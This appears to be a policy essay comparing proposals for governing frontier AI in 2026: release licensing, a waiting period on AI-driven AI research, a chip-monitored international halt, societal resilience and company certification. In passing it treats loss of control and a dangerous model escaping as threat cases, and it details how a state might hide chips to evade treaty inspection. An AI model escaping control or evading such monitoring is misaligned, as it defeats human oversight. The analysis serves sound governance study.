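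Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation changes what makes money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. David Sacks makes a similar accusation, although he rejects regulation. He and the investor Bill Gurley have suggested that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve their lead (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*).

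Critics can accuse a leading company of self-interest both when it calls a halt impossible and when it asks everyone to slow down. Both accusations may be fair, and they are a good reason not to take the company's word for anything, but a self-serving claim can still be true. For example, Amodei benefits if people believe that rivals would replace Anthropic, and the small gaps between the American companies suggest that they would.

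Critics of the self-fulfilling argument usually reply that the incentives are real, whatever people say about them. Martin points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September announcements. Investment in AI could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year, so a slowdown would affect the whole economy. Governments also expect military advantages from AI. Arbel and Tokson concede that without the idea of a race, normal competition would continue and development would not stall, but they think companies would take more time over testing.

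The self-fulfilling argument therefore explains the speed of AI development much better than it explains why AI is being developed at all. Talk can change whether a rival wants to continue and whether a government will make it stop, but not what engineers know or how many chips the rival owns. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will sooner or later invent whatever can be invented. Even if that is right, a government could delay a dangerous invention for years, but it probably won't if its officials think any attempt would fail.

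John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". He meant this as a reason for pessimism, but it also implies that better information could change the result. A chief executive's promise gives rivals little information, because they cannot see whether the company is keeping it. They would have a much better reason to believe that a company had stopped a training run if inspectors could confirm it.

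## What each form of governance assumes about reversal

People who agree that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build AI still disagree about what governments should do. The case against halting one developer has four premises: others know the method, some of them have the means to use it, they have a motive to continue and nobody prevents them, and they would soon get a similar result. None of the main proposals for governing frontier AI depends on denying the first premise. They differ over which of the other three a government could make false, and over what to do if it can't.

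### Rules for individual developers

One approach treats frontier models like aircraft, which airlines can't fly until a regulator has approved the design. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a training-compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could lead to the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

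A rule that covers only releases leaves a developer free to train its next model and use it internally. By November Amodei had also proposed that companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and that the government have the power to stop them.

The United States already has a looser arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. This is why Conner calls the result de facto licensing. A company may still refuse to cooperate, but it now knows that officials can quickly force its product off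 the market.

That seems to describe the companies' incentives correctly. But an ordinary licence has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and outsiders could see none of these in June. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still give the government the power, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

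The effect of such rules depends on who the followers are. American followers are subject to the same law, so they can't sell what the leader must withhold. Foreign developers can, and if they release open weights, nobody can withdraw them. Suppose the government blocks a model in March because it is too good at hacking. Based on measurements from mid-2026, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between July and October. The rule would not stop the skill from spreading, but it would give hospitals and banks at least until July to repair their software. Ball makes the related point that watching the frontier gives governments a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do.

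Officials can test a finished model for 30 days without reducing the leading developer's lead by much, because the developer can continue its research and only its customers have to wait. Blocking a training run reduces the lead more, because every month of delay brings foreign rivals a month closer.

Rules for individual developers can therefore work even if foreign rivals have the knowledge, means and motive to catch up, provided that catching up takes long enough for someone to make use of the delay. The rules fail if nobody uses it, or if testing cannot show whether a model is dangerous or safe, a problem Anthropic had with its biological evaluations.

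### Coordinated pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed doing this in three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators to verify that it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls on chips in the meantime.

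In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a federal law. Three are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow development directly. One is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. The other, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, is a set of capability thresholds that would block a model's training or deployment unless its safety and security had improved to match. All five would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could pass stricter laws.

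In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes three ways to slow AI down. Governments could limit inputs such as compute, require a model to pass safety standards before development continues, or allow only so much progress in a given time. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because compute is easy to measure, but that they are also fairly easy to game. The same chips can answer a customer's question or write code for the next model, and an inspector who only counts chips can't tell which they are doing. Safety standards require someone to decide how safe a model must be. A limit on progress requires an agreed measure of it, and none of the existing indexes is precise enough to settle a legal dispute over a few months of progress.

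Leicht would use all three in sequence. He expects American politicians to want to slow AI fairly soon, whether or not China agrees, and warns that without a well-designed method they will use a crude one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

### How a waiting period slows AI research

The speed limit is the most novel of the five principles. It targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in minor ways for years, for example by having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei considers it dangerous for models to build successive generations of models without human involvement or understanding. To prevent this, the speed limit would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

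Suppose each new model takes four months of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research as soon as researchers can use it. If they have to wait two months before using each new model, they must keep using older ones in the meantime.

| Model | Arrives without a wait | Arrives with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |
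| Third | Month 7 | Month 9 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 7.5 | Month 10 | 2.5 months |
| Fifth | Month 7.75 | Month 11 | 3.25 months |

The second model arrives in month 7 because researchers do half the work at the old speed, which takes two months, and the other half at double speed, which takes one. The wait for the faster speed has little effect at first and more as research accelerates. Without it, the intervals in this example would shrink so fast that any number of models would arrive before month 8.

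Lifland reports similar results from a more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and rest on the generous assumption that companies wait after every small improvement. In the same model, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference between those 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company.

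In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The company's staffing decisions may matter more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 people, including several of the most senior leaders of capability research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

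### Whether the American lead is long enough

A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than the American lead over China, which has averaged seven months, but it would use up at least half of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect Chinese developers to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The evidence on distillation supports this, provided that all the American developers slow down.

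Amodei would protect the United States' lead with tighter export controls. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) lists three export control bills that Amodei supports, and agrees with him that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is already longer than the American lead, and Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The government would negotiate an international slowdown during the pause. If China refused, the companies would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. This plan resembles Irving's pause, which would end if nobody followed, but governments would also take part.

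Congress would have to pass a law first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Their leaders have joined the calls for legislation, but President Trump has dismissed those calls and could veto a bill.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agree to slow down together without government support risk violating antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A promise to delay new models looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

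Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" refers to the suspicion that the leading companies want to keep competitors out. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Critics on the left agreed, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

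Coordinating a slowdown carries legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, reported nine days after Amodei's September essay, alleging that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and does not let competitors decide otherwise. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies can weigh safety against a loss of competition.

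Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the agreement. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for blocking dangerous requests is probably easy to defend, but it is much harder to defend an agreement that nobody will train a larger model before a certain date.

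The antitrust obstacle applies to private agreements. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to agree with each other. A single company can also wait on its own, as Anthropic has. Antitrust law is therefore a small problem for Amodei's legislation but a large one for plans in which companies act together before Congress does. One such plan is Scott Alexander's Plan C, in which the leading companies pause together at the last moment, when they might not have time to ask for a review letter.

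Pacing assumes that others know the method and that foreign developers want to continue. It relies on a law to hold back rivals at home and on chip controls to slow those abroad. It would fail if companies found ways around the limits, or if the slowdown lasted longer than the lead over foreign developers.

### An international halt enforced through chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to hold back AI development in every country at once. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek's R1, which used about four times the maximum, would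 have been banned, though DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, would have been allowed under monitoring. People could keep using existing models considered safe.

Governments would track AI chips, and anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need more than six years to complete 10^24 operations. The draft treaty also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make its terms harder to verify. Without that prohibition, better algorithms would gradually make the limits useless.

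Supporters of a halt think the public would hardly notice it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people could keep their chatbots, and favours exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight. Which other uses could continue would depend on verification. A data centre's owner could stay in business if inspectors can confirm that it is only running an existing model. Otherwise, they may have to shut it down to be sure. The website also suggests building remote shutdown switches into chips, but describes them as a cheap extra precaution that would not solve the problem alone.

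Researchers have proposed many ways to check what chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips record snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could later rerun short parts of the training and see whether the results match. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several of these at once. But according to the report, engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

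### Cheating and surveillance

A state could easily break the letter of the treaty, since about 100 hidden H100s could exceed its limit of 10^24 operations within a year. The resulting model would be weaker than those people already have, so the violation might not matter much.

A dangerous violation would take more. For example, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, but a state willing to spend a year on it would need only about 25,000. With their servers and cooling, these chips would use roughly 35 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre, so inspectors could not count on noticing the building and would have to account for the chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the state would need only about one in 800 of them. Smugglers are thought to have brought four times as many chips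 as the state would need into China in 2024 alone.

The margin also shrinks with time. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed every eight months, the same state would need only about 3,000 chips two years later. The treaty's ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but it is the hardest part to enforce, because a few mathematicians working on training methods would be even easier to hide than the Soviet Union's biological weapons laboratories.

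The objection about surveillance, which OpenAI's founders raised in 2023, also applies most strongly to enforcing the research ban. Few private citizens own 16 of the best AI chips, so a register of chips would intrude mainly on companies and universities. But to stop research, a government would have to monitor what specialists publish, and perhaps what they discuss with each other. If algorithms improved anyway, it would have to lower the limit on chips until the limit covered ordinary computers.

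Some of these problems would be less serious in a short halt, because secret research takes time to produce results and a state that starts with no hidden chips needs time to collect them. A five-year treaty would require much less intrusive inspection than a fifty-year one.

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have only begun to talk. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control". A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and regular contact might make harder negotiations possible. But neither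 leader has publicly accepted a limit on training or offered to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

A treaty could succeed even if everyone knew how to build advanced AI, because it would take away the means and change the motives. It would fail if the United States or China refused to join, or joined but hid enough chips.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor assume the opposite, that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do. They argue that limiting AI to a few trusted developers is brittle because a single leak or theft defeats it, and they would rather strengthen defences where harm occurs. An email provider, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also favour measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

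Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that the time before a dangerous capability spreads should serve as an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading model can do something dangerous, governments know that many people will be able to do it later, and they can prepare. If a model can help design a virus, for example, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders before open models reach the same level. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes measures that prevent a harmful use, defend against it while it happens, or repair the damage. Its examples include elections, computer networks and the risk of losing control to AI systems.

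Resilience works if the defence is ready before the buffer ends. For hacking, the buffer is four to seven months. A software company can fix a known flaw in that time, but a hospital may not have installed the fix on every machine. Anthropic tried to use such a buffer by restricting the release of Mythos. Leicht worries that defenders could still be recovering from Mythos when an open-weight equivalent appears.

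Pacing can shorten the buffer. Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous skill in month 12 and an open-weight follower reaches it in month 19, which gives defenders seven months to prepare. If a waiting period delays the leader by four months and the follower keeps its pace, attackers still get the skill in month 19, but defenders have only three months to work with it first. A leader that finishes on schedule and gives defenders early access preserves all seven months. This is a good argument against slowing the leader if misuse is the main concern and the follower doesn't depend on the leader's models. If the follower does depend on them, it will also be delayed, so defenders will lose less time.

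However, the buffer doesn't help against loss of control if the first dangerous model escapes, because it begins only when a leading developer has that model. Kapoor and Narayanan think such a disaster is unlikely, partly because they expect AI to change the world slowly. Someone who disagrees will find resilience alone inadequate, even if it is useful against hackers and terrorists.

This approach accepts nearly all of the claim that AI can't be reversed. It depends only on a lag of some months and on defences that can be built, though Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about such defences in biology.

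### Governing the few largest companies

Most rules for frontier AI apply to models above a certain amount of training compute. Ball thinks this is a mistake, because today's frontier soon becomes ordinary and the rules end up covering small firms that can't afford to comply. Many of the thresholds were designed before reasoning models appeared and excluded some that were plainly at the frontier. Developers now change their models so often that it may become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

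Ball would regulate the company instead. The rules could then cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices. California's SB 53 partly does this by applying its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. A small firm that reaches the compute threshold has lighter obligations.

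In Ball's plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to take part. A certified company would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Several bodies could compete on cost and on how they check compliance, and the government would oversee them to stop them from lowering their standards to attract companies. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

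The protection from lawsuits is the main incentive to join, but Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for carelessness. A company that can still be sued has a reason to do more than the certifier requires. But without the protection, a voluntary system may attract only companies that were already careful, unless customers or insurers insist on certification.

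Certifiers also depend on the companies for business. A strict certifier could lose clients to a lenient one unless government oversight was good enough to prevent it. Karpf objects more generally to an industry that polices itself, and a certifier with five possible customers would not be very independent of them.

Ball's approach assumes that few companies can afford to lead the field, which is currently true. It aims to make whoever is at the frontier more careful, so it mainly addresses one part of the fourth premise, that the replacement would be similar. It doesn't assume that anyone will stop, and it doesn't try to prevent replacement. It would fail if a developer outside the system caught up, or if dangerous capabilities became cheap enough for small firms. Ball presents it as a system for the transition to advanced AI and expects that different rules may be needed afterwards.

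### The approaches and the premises

Several of these approaches can operate together. A government could license its own developers and strengthen hospitals' defences while it negotiated a treaty. The approaches are compatible with different premises, as the table shows.

| Approach | 1. Others know the method | 2. Others have the means | 3. Others have a motive, and nobody prevents them | 4. They arrive soon, with a similar result |
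|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for individual developers | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts abroad, but the law restrains rivals at home | Needs followers to be late enough for others to prepare |
| Coordinated pacing | Accepts | Weakens for China through export controls | Accepts abroad, but the law slows rivals at home | Needs a lead longer than the slowdown |
| International halt through chips | Accepts, but bans further research | Makes false by monitoring chips | Makes false by treaty, if the US and China both comply | Makes false for as long as inspectors can find hidden chips |
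| Resilience | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, if defences are ready within the lag |
| Governing the few largest companies | Accepts | Needs the means to stay with a few companies | Accepts | Tries to make whoever leads more careful |
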